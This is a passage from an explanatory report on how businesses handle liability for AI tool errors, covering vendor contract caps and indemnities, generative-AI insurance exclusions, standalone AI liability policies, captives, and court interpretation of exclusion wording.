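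The vendor's IP indemnity doesn't apply, so the retailer would have to prove that the vendor broke the contract or was negligent. That would be difficult, because the vendor never promised accurate text and told its customers to check it. The retailer would most likely recover nothing.

If the retailer did win, the twelve-month cap would limit its recovery to $100,000, leaving it to pay the remaining $2.9 million. The cap would cover the whole loss only if the retailer had spent 30 times as much on the tool.

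Different contract terms or a different kind of claim would change the result. The last three rows below also hold only if the vendor has the money to pay.

| Claim and contract | Vendor pays | Retailer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Disparagement; vendor not liable | $0 | $3 million |
| Disparagement; vendor liable up to 12 months' fees | $100,000 | $2.9 million |
| Disparagement; negotiated indemnity with a $2 million cap | $2 million | $1 million |
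| Copyright; IP indemnity outside the cap and all conditions met | $3 million | $0 |
| Copyright; IP indemnity inside the cap | $100,000 | $2.9 million |

The retailer could end up even worse off than in the second row. In many contracts, each side waives claims for indirect losses. The vendor could argue that the retailer's payment to its rival was an indirect loss, and that the vendor therefore owes nothing.

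### Relying on the vendor's insurance

A business can ask for coverage under the vendor's insurance as well as an indemnity. Two documents with very different effects come up in these negotiations.

An additional insured is a person or business that the vendor's insurer agrees to cover under the vendor's policy. If someone sues the retailer over the vendor's chatbot, the retailer can ask that insurer to defend it. The retailer doesn't have to wait for the vendor to pay, and the cover can still apply if the vendor goes bankrupt.

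A certificate of insurance only summarizes the vendor's policies, listing their dates and limits, usually on one page. The standard US certificate states that it gives the holder no rights and doesn't change the policy. A retailer that holds a certificate but isn't an additional insured cannot claim on the vendor's policy.

An AI exclusion in the vendor's policy can make both the certificate of insurance and the additional insured endorsement nearly useless for AI claims, because an additional insured gets the vendor's cover with the vendor's exclusions. Suppose a retailer is an additional insured on its chatbot vendor's $5 million commercial general liability policy, which includes the generative AI exclusion CG 40 47. The certificate would correctly show a $5 million policy. But if a customer follows the chatbot's advice, breathes toxic fumes and sues, the vendor's insurer can refuse to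 defend the retailer because the injury arose out of generative AI. The retailer's own insurer can refuse for the same reason.

The indemnity doesn't depend on the policy's wording, so the vendor still owes whatever it promised. But without insurance it has to pay from its own funds, which may be enough for Microsoft but not for a start-up.

Honigman calls additional-insured status "false comfort" if the customer hasn't checked what the policy covers. It also points out that technology E&O policies, the kind most relevant to AI vendors, often exclude losses from invented AI output, IP infringement and data disclosure. The retailer should therefore ask for the AI-related endorsements and definitions, not only the certificate. It should ask again each year, because the vendor's insurer can add an exclusion at renewal while the software contract still has two years to run.

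### What to ask for, and why vendors refuse

Honigman recommends five changes to an AI vendor's contract:

- proof that the vendor's insurance covers AI risks such as invented output and discrimination
- AI-specific insurance as a condition of the contract
- an IP indemnity outside the liability cap
- an exception to the waiver of indirect losses for third-party claims over AI output
- accuracy thresholds, service levels or a duty to fix problems, in place of a blanket disclaimer of warranties

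A customer of OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft that meets the conditions already has the uncapped IP indemnity. The exception for third-party claims would stop the vendor from arguing that the retailer's $3 million was an indirect loss, but the twelve-month cap would still apply. The cap would normally also limit the retailer's damages if the advertising tool fell short of a promised 99% accuracy, and a tool that met that threshold could still write a sentence that caused a large loss.

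The retailer needs an indemnity that isn't on Honigman's list. It would cover claims over *false or harmful* output and have its own higher cap. A vendor might accept a cap equal to the limit of an insurance policy that covers those claims. Insurance would then back the indemnity, and the vendor would know the most it could lose.

Vendors reply that they cannot insure this risk either. Honigman accepts that tight liability limits are essential for a vendor without adequate insurance. For example, a small vendor with 1,000 customers that each pay $100,000 a year would earn $100 million a year. If one fault in its model led to a $3 million claim against each of 50 customers, unlimited indemnities would cost it $150 million. It would probably fail, and most of those customers would collect only part of what it owed them. Insurers also say they exclude AI because one fault can lead to many claims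 at once.

That is a good argument against unlimited liability, but it doesn't justify a cap of one year's fees, which is unrelated to the harm a tool can do or to what the vendor can afford. It also doesn't settle who should pay for a particular mistake. The retailer's staff can read an advertisement before publishing it, and the vendor can't, so it seems fair for the retailer to bear much of that risk. Hiring software is closer to the reverse, because the retailer can't see why the tool ranks one applicant above another, while the vendor can test it for bias across many employers.

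*Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, the Hill and Pocock study that Honigman cites, also concludes that vendors' caps and limited indemnities leave AI users exposed. Hill and Pocock's employer, Gallagher Re, and its partner Testudo benefit if businesses insure against that exposure, but the vendors' own terms support the conclusion.

Honigman believes that large customers have more leverage than vendors usually admit, though it gives no example of a customer that won better terms. Some contracts do give customers more than the standard terms. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, agreed in one filed contract to indemnify its customer for security incidents and privacy violations as well as IP claims. The federal version of the OpenAI agreement drops the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and lifts the liability cap for injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. These changes may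 reflect legal limits more than bargaining, because federal agencies generally cannot promise open-ended payments.

A café that clicks "I agree" on a website won't get terms like these. Anthropic can also change its standard terms on 30 days' notice, so the café should check them more than once. If the café can't improve the contract, it can still limit how it uses the tool, for example to draft menus but not to answer questions about allergies.

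### Mobley v. Workday

The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* shows how one AI tool can create legal risk for both its vendor and the businesses that use it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, which sells human-resources systems, and received no offers. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, alleging that its tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disabilities.

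Workday argued that discrimination laws written for employers and employment agencies did not cover it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, agreed that Workday was not an employment agency but let much of the case continue. She reasoned that if employers hand over their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants to another company, that company may be their agent and liable under the same laws.

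In May 2025 Lin let the age claims proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could choose to join. She did not decide in that order whether the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did.

After these rulings, vendors that sell hiring tools may face discrimination claims themselves, but the rulings don't protect their customers. An applicant can sue the employer, the vendor or both, and an employer is often responsible for what its agent does. The retailer's EPLI policy has an absolute AI exclusion, so an indemnity from its recruitment vendor might be its only outside source of money for such a claim.

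The retailer probably couldn't make the vendor share the cost unless their contract required it. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that an employer liable for sex discrimination in pay had no right under federal law to make the unions involved contribute. Courts may apply the same reasoning to a software vendor.

A court might not enforce even a written indemnity. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to let an apartment developer pass all its liability under disability and housing laws to its architect, because that would weaken the developer's reason to obey those laws. The retailer's lawyers should check how local courts treat indemnities for employment discrimination before the retailer pays extra for one.

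If such an indemnity is available, it should cover claims that the tool's ranking caused discrimination, intentional or not. The vendor will probably want an exception for criteria that the retailer chose, such as an instruction to prefer recent graduates. That's reasonable, but the exception should not apply merely because the retailer switched the tool on. The retailer should also ask for the vendor's bias tests and for records of how the tool ranked each applicant, because it will need them to defend itself even if the vendor pays nothing.

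### When a customer requires the missing cover

A business can also be the vendor in these negotiations, and its customers may require it to carry insurance that its own policy no longer provides.

Construction is a clear case because its contracts depend heavily on insurance. A building's owner usually requires the main contractor to carry CGL cover with a stated limit, name the owner as an additional insured and supply a certificate. The main contractor then demands much the same from each subcontractor. Many contracts also require cover for finished work to last several years after the job ends.

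Cohen Seglias gives examples of AI errors that could lead to excluded claims on a building site, including a wrong structural calculation, an invented specification and a faulty project schedule. A faulty schedule could kill someone if a crew followed it and removed the supports before the concrete had hardened.

Suppose the contractor who used AI to work out the steel for a parking deck had promised the deck's owner $2 million of CGL cover until 2031. The contractor had no AI exclusion in its policy when it signed the contract in 2026, but its insurer adds one, CG 40 47, at the 2027 renewal. The deck cracks in 2028 and damages the cars below, and the car owners sue both the contractor and the deck's owner.

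The contractor's insurer may now refuse to defend either of them. The contractor promised to keep insurance in place for five years, but its insurer could change the policy every year. The deck's owner could then sue the contractor for breaking that promise. If the owner won, the contractor might have to pay roughly what the insurance would have paid, and CGL policies don't normally cover a broken promise to buy insurance.

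Whether the contractor has broken its promise depends on how the contract describes the insurance. If the contract requires only $2 million of CGL cover on standard ISO forms, the contractor could argue that it complied, because CG 40 47 is itself a standard ISO form. A contract that lists forbidden exclusions is stricter. The American Institute of Architects' 2017 insurance exhibit, which many US projects use, forbids exclusions for roofing and earth movement, among others, where the work involves them. The exhibit predates the AI exclusions, but an owner could easily add one to the list.

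Nobody seems to have published figures on how many owners now do this. If they start, the pressure could spread quickly, because most of the AI exclusion filings Trades Coverage counted were for policies that contractors and other small businesses commonly buy. A main contractor might then have few subcontractors that could meet the owner's terms.

A contractor with an AI exclusion should tell the customer before signing, since an insurance certificate probably won't show it. The contractor could offer to keep generative AI out of structural calculations and have an engineer check any AI-written schedule. The customer might accept those controls in place of the missing cover. For future renewals, the contractor can ask to promise only insurance that is available at a reasonable price, so that its insurer's decision doesn't automatically put it in breach.

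## Buying AI-specific cover or keeping the risk

A vendor's capped payment may leave most of a large claim unpaid, so a business with an AI exclusion has to decide whether to insure the rest or pay it itself. Insurers now sell affirmative AI cover, which expressly covers specified AI losses. Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies haven't bought an AI-specific policy.

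### Endorsements and standalone policies

An endorsement that mentions AI may only confirm cover the business already has. Davis's *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance* reports that Alexandra Bretschneider, of the broker Johnson Kendall Johnson, had seen cyber insurers add endorsements to make clear that they still intended to pay when an attacker used AI. The cyber insurer Coalition announced one in March 2024 that treats a payment instruction sent with a deepfake as funds transfer fraud. If a criminal clones the finance director's voice and persuades a clerk to send $200,000, the endorsement prevents a dispute over whether the use of AI affects cover. It does not cover a business's liability when its chatbot gives dangerous advice.

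Fenwick warns that an endorsement confirming AI cover may limit that cover to the scenarios it lists. If the list names deepfake calls but not AI-written emails, the insurer could argue that the policy doesn't cover the emails. The business can ask for a sentence stating that the endorsement doesn't reduce any other cover.

Other endorsements add cover. In March 2026 HSB, a specialty insurer owned by the German reinsurer Munich Re, introduced one for small and medium-sized businesses. It covers bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury that result from the business's use of AI. HSB sells it only through partner insurers, so a business can get it only if its own insurer is one of them. This doesn't contradict Trades Coverage's finding that no state-licensed insurer sold contractors a standalone replacement, because HSB's product is added to another policy.

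AXA XL, which insures large businesses, added a generative AI endorsement to its cyber policy in October 2024, according to CSIS. The endorsement covers data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), infringement of usage rights, and violations of the EU's AI Act. It applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models, not to users of third-party services such as ChatGPT. The retailer bought its chatbot from a vendor, so it would probably get nothing from the endorsement. CSIS explains that an underwriter can check a model's training data and testing when the customer controls the model, but can't easily do so when the customer rents it.

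The insurer Corgi sells AI modules that a business adds to a technology E&O policy, so a business without such a policy couldn't use them. PYMNTS lists Corgi among the sellers of standalone AI policies, but Insurance Journal's *Tech Update* (2026) states that Corgi's cover isn't standalone. CFC put explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026, according to CSIS. A CFC customer has to compare the old and new wordings to find out whether the new one covers more.

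A standalone policy has its own limit, so an AI claim doesn't use up the limit of the business's other policies. But two insurers may each argue that the other should pay. The Lloyd's of London insurer Chaucer and Armilla, a firm that sells AI policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, address this through a joint arrangement called Vanguard AI. Chaucer's policy pays for breaches, ransomware and outages, and Armilla's pays when the AI goes wrong without a cyber event. The two agree in advance how to divide a loss. The arrangement offers at least $25 million for AI losses and $10 million for cyber losses.

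### What makes a policy pay

Most AI liability policies pay when somebody makes a claim against the business. Testudo, which sells on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, offers one such policy. Founder Shield's *Generative AI Liability Insurance*, a broker's guide to the policy, describes it as "claims-made-and-reported", which means the business must also report the claim during the policy period.

A performance trigger doesn't require a claim against the business. The insurer and the business choose a measure, such as the share of fraudulent payments that a model stops, and agree on a minimum level. If the model does worse than that, the insurer pays for the resulting loss. Munich Re has sold this kind of cover since 2018 under the name aiSure, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that payment doesn't depend on anyone being legally liable.

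Suppose a payments company insures its model to stop 99.9% of fraudulent payments, a level that the podcast Data Science Conversations gives as one of Munich Re's guarantees for card fraud. In a year with 100,000 fraudulent payments of $80 each, a model at that level would miss 100. If it stops only 98.9%, it misses 1,100, and a policy that covers the shortfall would pay $80,000 for the extra 1,000, even if nobody sued the company.

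Munich Re offers aiSure to AI vendors and to businesses that use AI. A vendor can insure a guarantee it gives its customers. For example, Munich Re's *aiSure* describes Barker, a company whose AI values luxury goods used as collateral for loans. Barker promises to pay lenders the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers that promise. A carmaker could insure its own losses from an AI inspection system that passes too many faulty cars. Munich Re also sells cover for lawsuits, including claims that AI hiring software discriminated against applicants.

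The insurer Mosaic had found the outputs of large language models too unpredictable to insure, but in February 2026 it began selling aiSure cover to AI vendors. This is consistent with its earlier view because the cover insures a measured level of performance, not everything a model might produce. Dennis Bertram of Mosaic told The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, that the company sets each performance threshold according to the model and the vendor's guarantee. The cover has a limit of 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026).

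Munich Re describes this cover as suited to frequent, small errors, but it may be useless against a single severe one. If the retailer insured its chatbot at 99% accuracy on safety questions and the chatbot answered 99.99% correctly, the policy would pay nothing even if a wrong answer put a customer in hospital.

Some policies mix the two approaches. Armilla launched its policy in 2025 with a trigger for AI that fails to perform as intended and causes damage. In one of its current examples, a procurement firm's AI agent falls below an accuracy level set in the policy and sends orders to the wrong suppliers, and clients claim their extra costs from the firm. Buyers may want to ask which kinds of claim depend on a performance threshold like this one.

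### The main products

Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, sell standalone policies. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* advertises limits of up to $25 million for each customer but $5 million for each model. A retailer with one chatbot and one advertising tool could insure them for $10 million at most, and perhaps for $5 million if Armilla counted them as one model.

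Testudo's limit was $8.5 million at its launch in January 2026, according to Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd's*. The Lloyd's insurer Atrium later announced that it and QBE had joined Testudo's backers, which raised the limit to $9.25 million.

AIUC has the highest limit, $50 million according to CSIS. It covers AI vendors and their customers when an AI agent fails, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). Cover that explicitly includes AI agents may soon become more important because, according to CSIS, ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agents.

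| Product | Buyer | What triggers payment | Limit | Injury and property damage | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | AI vendors and users | Performance below an agreed level, or a lawsuit | Negotiated; 15 million through Mosaic | Negotiated | Needs evidence of past performance |
| Armilla | AI vendors and users | A third party's claim or a regulator's investigation | $25 million in total; $5 million per model | Lists property damage but not bodily injury | Armilla reviews each system |
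| Testudo | US users of generative AI with revenue up to $10 billion | A claim made and reported in the policy period | $9.25 million | Both | No cover for AI vendors, ordinary cyberattacks or intentional misuse |
| AIUC | Vendors of AI agents and their customers | Failure of an agent | $50 million | Not stated | Terms depend on an audit |
| Corgi | Technology firms and businesses that run AI in production | Depends on the modules chosen | Not stated | Not stated | Needs a technology E&O policy |
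| HSB | Small and medium-sized businesses | A lawsuit over the business's use of AI | Partner insurers can approve up to $100,000 | Both | Available only through partner insurers |
| CFC | Customers of seven CFC product lines | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy |
| AXA XL | Cyber customers with their own generative AI models | Data poisoning, usage-rights infringement or EU AI Act violations | Not stated | Not stated | No cover for users of third-party models |
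| Coalition | Cyber customers | AI-related security failures and deepfake payment fraud | Depends on the policy | Not stated | Does not address bad advice from a chatbot |

Prices for individual products are hard to find because underwriters set them case by case. PYMNTS cites annual premiums of a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars for standalone policies, with limits from $2 million to $50 million.

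### Replacing what CG 40 47 removes

CG 40 47 removes cover for AI-related bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from a commercial general liability policy, so AI cover for financial losses alone would fill little of the gap. Testudo and HSB clearly cover all three. In one of Founder Shield's examples for Testudo, an AI scheduling tool approves a heavy lift onto concrete that hasn't set, and the slab cracks and destroys someone else's property.

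Armilla (2026) announced in January that its policy was adding cover for damage to third parties' property, along with some traditional general liability cover. Bretschneider told Davis that the policy covered neither bodily injury nor property damage, but this probably referred to the older version. Armilla's current list of what the policy covers still doesn't mention bodily injury, so a business that needs that cover should get written confirmation.

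Munich Re lists both kinds of harm among the losses AI can cause and offers to tailor its cover, so the buyer has to negotiate to have them covered. Public descriptions of AIUC's and Corgi's cover mention neither.

AI cover can also duplicate a CGL policy. In one of HSB's examples, an AI-controlled air-conditioning system makes a floor wet and somebody slips. If the system can't create content, CG 40 47 may not apply, and the CGL policy should still pay. The new cover is worth more to a business with an absolute AI exclusion.

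Mismatched definitions could be worse than duplicate cover. After an accident with the forklift's vision system, for example, the CGL insurer might say the system is generative AI and the AI insurer might say it isn't, so neither pays. To avoid this, the business can ask the AI insurer to copy the CGL exclusion's definition word for word.

The two policies may also cover different periods, because most CGL policies are occurrence policies and Testudo's is claims-made. The contractor whose 2026 AI estimate weakened a parking deck would need an AI policy that is in force when the claims arrive in 2028 or later and that covers work from 2026. If the contractor had let its AI cover lapse in 2027, it would have no cover for the collapse despite having paid a year's premium.

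### The retailer's $2.9 million

The retailer would struggle to find one policy for all its AI uses. Testudo or HSB could cover a claim from the customer who followed the chatbot's safety advice. Munich Re's lawsuit cover is the closest match for the hiring software, because it expressly includes discrimination claims over software that screens applicants.

In Armilla's own example, which resembles the invented discount, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist and customers bring a class action. Armilla pays the settlement and agreed defence costs, less a deductible and up to the limit. But a retailer that honoured invented discounts to keep its customers happy might have no claim for the policy to pay, so it should ask the insurer before paying anyone.

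The retailer spent $800,000 on its defence and $2.2 million on the settlement over the false advertisement about a rival's deck stain. In the better of the two outcomes under the vendor's standard contract, the vendor paid $100,000 and the retailer bore the remaining $2.9 million.

Suppose the retailer had bought an AI policy with a $50,000 retention and a $2 million limit that includes defence costs. Assume the policy covers disparagement of a rival's products, and that the retailer bought it before publishing the advertisement and kept it in force until it had reported the claim. Assume also that the insurer pays its full limit on top of the retention, and that the retailer keeps the vendor's $100,000.

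The retailer pays the first $50,000 of its defence, and the insurer pays the other $750,000. That leaves $1.25 million of the limit for the $2.2 million settlement, so the retailer pays the remaining $950,000. The vendor's $100,000 reduces the retailer's total cost from $1 million to $900,000.

| Terms | Vendor pays | AI insurer pays | Retailer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI policy | $100,000 | $0 | $2.9 million |
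| $2 million limit, including defence costs | $100,000 | $2 million | $900,000 |
| Same policy, but the vendor isn't liable | $0 | $2 million | $1 million |
| $2 million limit, with defence costs on top | $100,000 | $2.75 million | $150,000 |
| $100,000 limit, including defence costs | $100,000 | $100,000 | $2.8 million |

The retailer would have saved $750,000 if the insurer had paid defence costs on top of the limit. Testudo's policy pays them out of the limit, so a longer lawsuit leaves less money for the settlement. A business choosing between two $2 million policies should therefore check this term before comparing premiums.

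Changing the other assumptions makes less difference. If the retention counts towards the limit, the insurer pays $1.95 million and the retailer $950,000. The insurer might claim the vendor's $100,000, because an insurer that pays a loss can usually pursue whoever caused it. With that change alone, the retailer would pay $1 million.

The last row uses $100,000, the amount HSB's partner insurers can approve on their own, according to Jones in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*. That could be enough to settle a café's dispute over a copied photograph but would barely help with a $3 million suit.

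### What underwriters ask for

Testudo asks applicants for relatively little information. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) of S&P Global that it could quote a price within an hour from broad facts about the customer's business, its AI application and the underlying model's supplier. Founder Shield says the price also depends on revenue, whether customers see the AI's output, and how easily an error could cause physical harm. The retailer could answer most of these questions from its audit.

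Before insuring a model, Munich Re examines how the developer trained, updates and monitors it, then uses past results to estimate how likely it is to fall below the agreed level of performance. To insure its chatbot this way, the retailer might have to check the chatbot's answers to a few thousand past questions. Those results would become less reliable evidence whenever the vendor changed the underlying model, and a business that has just adopted a tool has no past results to use.

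AIUC relies on a certificate. It tests AI agents against AIUC-1, a set of requirements it created. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, put its product through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories and became the first company with insurance based on the certificate. ElevenLabs reports that one of its customers, which built an agent to answer property enquiries, earned certification in four weeks.

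Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, sees a conflict of interest in this arrangement because AIUC writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he compares it to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would cost them money when certified agents failed. That is fair to the extent that AIUC bears the losses. But its co-founder Rune Kvist describes other insurers as offering the cover, and if they pay most of the claims, AIUC would have less incentive to certify strictly.

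Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and the vendor chooses which agent to certify. A retailer should check whether a vendor's certificate applies to the version and features it is buying, and whether the vendor's insurance covers customers as additional insureds.

Insurers outside this specialist market are likely to ask for more evidence too. Insurance professionals surveyed by Gallagher Re expected new renewal questionnaires and closer attention to AI governance, according to Captive.com's *Gallagher Re* (2026). Bretschneider expects D&O and E&O underwriters to ask how a business checks AI results before relying on them, much as cyber underwriters ask whether staff phone a supplier before changing its bank details.

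### Why the limits are small

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied. That is 30 times AIUC's highest limit of $50 million and 60 times Armilla's. CSIS reports that even OpenAI could get only about $300 million of cover. Most businesses that only use AI will never face a claim the size of Anthropic's, but a hospital group or a bank could easily face one above $50 million.

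Insurers keep limits low mainly because many customers could claim at once. If an insurer sold $25 million policies to 400 businesses that all used the same model, a fault in that model could in theory cost it $10 billion. Smaller limits keep that total within what the insurer can pay. The backers of these policies also seem cautious. Testudo's limit rose by only $750,000 when Atrium and QBE joined its panel.

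The shortage of loss data also keeps limits low. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, adds that AI agents seem to be gaining abilities faster than they become reliable, which makes failures more serious. It argues that limits in the billions are possible by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates, so buyers renewing in 2026 or 2027 can't count on them.

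A business can try to buy several AI policies in layers, as it does with excess liability cover. But the layers need matching definitions and triggers, and the products in the table differ in both, so two $10 million policies from different sellers might not add up to $20 million for the same claim.

Like Nick Studer of Marsh, Bretschneider thought insurers should adapt their existing policies rather than make businesses buy separate AI policies, although she made an exception for AI developers, which may need specially written E&O cover. Adapting existing policies would be simpler for buyers, but it doesn't help a business whose insurer has already attached CG 40 47 and won't remove it.

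### Paying losses directly

A business that buys no AI cover keeps the risk. It may choose to do this and set aside money for losses, or it may discover only after a claim that it had no cover. In Gallagher Re's survey, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

Keeping the risk makes most sense for small, frequent losses. If the retailer's chatbot offers 1,000 customers a false $40 discount, honouring it costs $40,000. A policy with a $50,000 retention wouldn't pay any of that, so the retailer needs the money ready whether or not it buys insurance.

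Large losses are harder to judge. Suppose an insurer offers the retailer $2 million of cover for $40,000 a year. If any claim would use the full limit, the premium would equal the average yearly loss when the chance of a claim was 2% a year. Nobody has the data to say whether the retailer's chance is higher or lower. The retailer can more easily estimate whether it would survive a $3 million payment. If it wouldn't, the policy may be worth buying even if the chance is well below 2%.

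If the retailer has already stopped its chatbot from answering safety questions, it can save its insurance budget for the hiring screen.

### Captives

A captive is an insurance company owned by the business it insures. The parent pays it premiums, and the captive invests the money and pays claims under a policy the two write together. That policy can cover AI losses that no outside insurer will accept. Fenwick suggests captives for risks that are hard to model, such as algorithmic errors or an AI model that loses accuracy over time, and for costs that fit poorly into ordinary policies, such as regulatory investigations.

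A captive finances a loss but doesn't remove it from the group. Suppose the retailer pays its captive $300,000 a year for three years, and the captive then faces the $2.9 million claim. Ignoring expenses and investment income, the captive has $900,000. The retailer must supply the other $2 million, either by putting more capital into the captive or by paying the rival directly. Together, the retailer and its captive lose the full $2.9 million.

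The captive can pass on some of the risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. But a reinsurer worried about AI may refuse or add the same exclusion that led the business to use a captive.

Captives can also cover part of a larger programme. Fenwick describes using one to pay a retention, or a layer between the retention and an outside insurer's policy. For example, the retailer might pay the first $50,000 of each AI claim, its captive the next $450,000, and an outside insurer anything above $500,000. The outside insurer might charge less or offer a higher limit because it no longer pays for smaller claims.

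A captive needs a licence, capital, accounts and usually a specialist manager, so it rarely suits a small business. A company that already has one for other risks can add AI cover much more cheaply. It should check its contracts first, because many customers require an insurer with a minimum financial-strength rating, which a captive may not have. The contractor that promised the deck's owner $2 million of CGL cover might still be in breach if its only AI cover came from its own captive.

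### Cover for what other policies exclude

Difference-in-conditions (DIC) cover pays when an exclusion or other restriction stops another policy from paying. It can also pay when the other policy's sublimit is too small. A business can buy DIC cover from an outside insurer or write it through a captive. Fenwick recommends it where several policies seem to apply to the same AI loss but each has a different gap.

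DIC cover could have helped the gym whose AI coaching app injured a member and whose CGL, E&O and cyber insurers could all deny the claim. A DIC policy could be written to pay for bodily injury whenever an AI exclusion defeats the CGL claim. The gym's owners would still bear the loss if the gym's captive issued the policy, but an outside insurer would bear it if it sold the policy instead.

The DIC policy should not adopt all the terms of the CGL policy, because it would then include the same AI exclusion and pay nothing. Its cover also should not depend on the CGL insurer being right to refuse a claim. Suppose the CGL insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an ordinary fall because a manager wrote the incident report with a chatbot. The DIC insurer could reply that the exclusion didn't apply and that the CGL insurer should pay. To avoid waiting years for a court to decide, the business can ask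 for DIC cover that begins when the CGL insurer refuses in writing and leaves the DIC insurer free to recover the money from the CGL insurer.

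## Contesting a claim denied under an AI exclusion

A business whose claim is denied under an AI exclusion can dispute the decision by letter and, if necessary, in court. No court seems to have interpreted one of these exclusions yet, so both sides would have to argue from decisions about older clauses. Under those decisions, a business is usually more likely to get the insurer to pay for its defence than to pay a judgment against it. The outcome may also depend on which state's law applies.

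### No ruling by December 2026

Alana McMullin said in July 2026 that there was no leading case, and she told Insurance Journal that she expected the first disputes to arise under D&O and E&O policies. In December Lyons was still writing about "coming coverage fights". No public report of a ruling on an AI exclusion or a lawsuit over one seems to have appeared by then, though a dispute could be under way in private arbitration or a little-watched state court.

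A coverage dispute under an occurrence policy that gained the exclusion in 2026 can start only after somebody suffers an injury and sues, and the insurer refuses the claim. Claims-made policies should produce disputes sooner, because a new exclusion can apply to mistakes made before it was added.

Insurers have also sued policyholders over other clauses. In February 2026 United States Liability Insurance Company asked a federal court to release it from defending the hotel company Retsel, after spending more than $1.5 million on the defence. The insurer says Retsel broke its duty to cooperate by overwhelming the defence lawyers with AI-written emails (Romero, *Insurer sues to drop $1.5 million defense over AI-generated email flood*). Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Sues Dentist Over Coverage for Web Tracker Litigation* (2025) describes a suit against Familia Dental in which Cincinnati Insurance relies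 on a general liability exclusion for the disclosure of personal information.

### Unclear wording

When a reasonable buyer could read an exclusion in two ways, courts normally choose the reading that preserves cover. Haynes Boone's *5 Issues for Policyholders Pursuing Recovery Litigation to Consider* explains that courts traditionally do this because the insurer wrote the words and was best placed to make them clear. To use this rule, a business has to show that the AI exclusion has a second reasonable meaning under which its claim is not excluded.

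Courts sometimes apply the rule generously. New York Appellate Digest describes a case in which a contractor's worker started a fire with welding equipment while preparing a bathroom floor for tiles. The policy excluded damage the contractor caused, except in "interior tile" work. The court held that the preparation counted as tile work and that the insurer had to pay.

In February 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled for Nichole Sliney Realty Team, a real-estate agency whose insurer, Mount Vernon, had refused to defend it in a copyright suit. The suit was over an architect's drawing that the agency had used in its marketing, according to Saylor's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiff’s Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings*. *Judge Applies Well-Established Rules of Policy Interpretation*, from Nossaman, reports that the judge found the exclusion ambiguous at the very least and ordered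 Mount Vernon to defend the agency and pay its legal fees in the coverage case. In *Paloma Resources v. Axis*, a federal appeals court threw out an insurer's win because of where the word "the" appeared in an exclusion, Policyholder Pulse reports.

The insurer responds that broad wording can still be clear. In *Practice Fusion, Inc. v. Freedom Specialty Insurance Company* (California Court of Appeal, 2024), a maker of health-records software wanted its D&O insurers to pay toward a settlement with the Department of Justice. The policies excluded claims over professional services without defining the term. The court still enforced the exclusion, as the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary points out, and held that designing medical alerts for drug companies was a professional service.

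AI exclusions also help the insurer by defining "artificial intelligence". Berkley's definition closely resembles the EU AI Act's, and the American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* suggests that such a definition could make the scope of cover more predictable. An insurer could also argue that the rule against the drafter doesn't apply to a clause the business negotiated. A business that rewrites an exclusion at renewal should therefore make sure the new wording is clear, because a court may not resolve ambiguity in its favor.

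The ambiguity argument will probably decide only cases near the edge of a definition. It is a good argument for the forklift's vision system, which gives a kind of "response" but creates no content. But a chatbot that told a customer to mix two dangerous cleaning products would clearly be generative AI.

### How courts read "arising out of"

ISO's forms and Berkley's exclusion both use the phrase "arising out of", which many courts read broadly even in an exclusion. Crawford, who represents policyholders, accepts that it generally requires only a causal connection, and Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that AI need not be the only cause. A policyholder would still argue that courts read exclusions narrowly, so AI must be a substantial cause of the injury.

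Florida is a difficult state for policyholders on this point. In *Taurus Holdings* (2005), cities had sued a gunmaker over the costs of gun violence, and its policies excluded injury "arising out of" its products. The Florida Supreme Court held that the phrase was unambiguous and required some connection with the guns, but not a direct cause, so the insurers didn't have to defend the gunmaker.

When an exclusion covers injuries "arising out of" an activity, Texas courts ask whether the injury would have happened without that activity. The Texas Supreme Court explained in *Utica National v. American Indemnity* (2004) that "due to" requires a more direct cause. A Texas business would therefore benefit if its insurer agreed, before a loss, to replace "arising out of" with "due to" in the exclusion.

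California courts have applied professional services exclusions in some cases and not in others. The Ninth Circuit (2015) reviewed two cases in which the exclusion didn't apply despite an obvious connection with professional work. In *Food Pro* (2008), a worker fell through a hole in a factory where the insured was an engineering consultant. In *North Counties* (2014), the insured had designed a dam, but the suit alleged that the insured had also built it carelessly.

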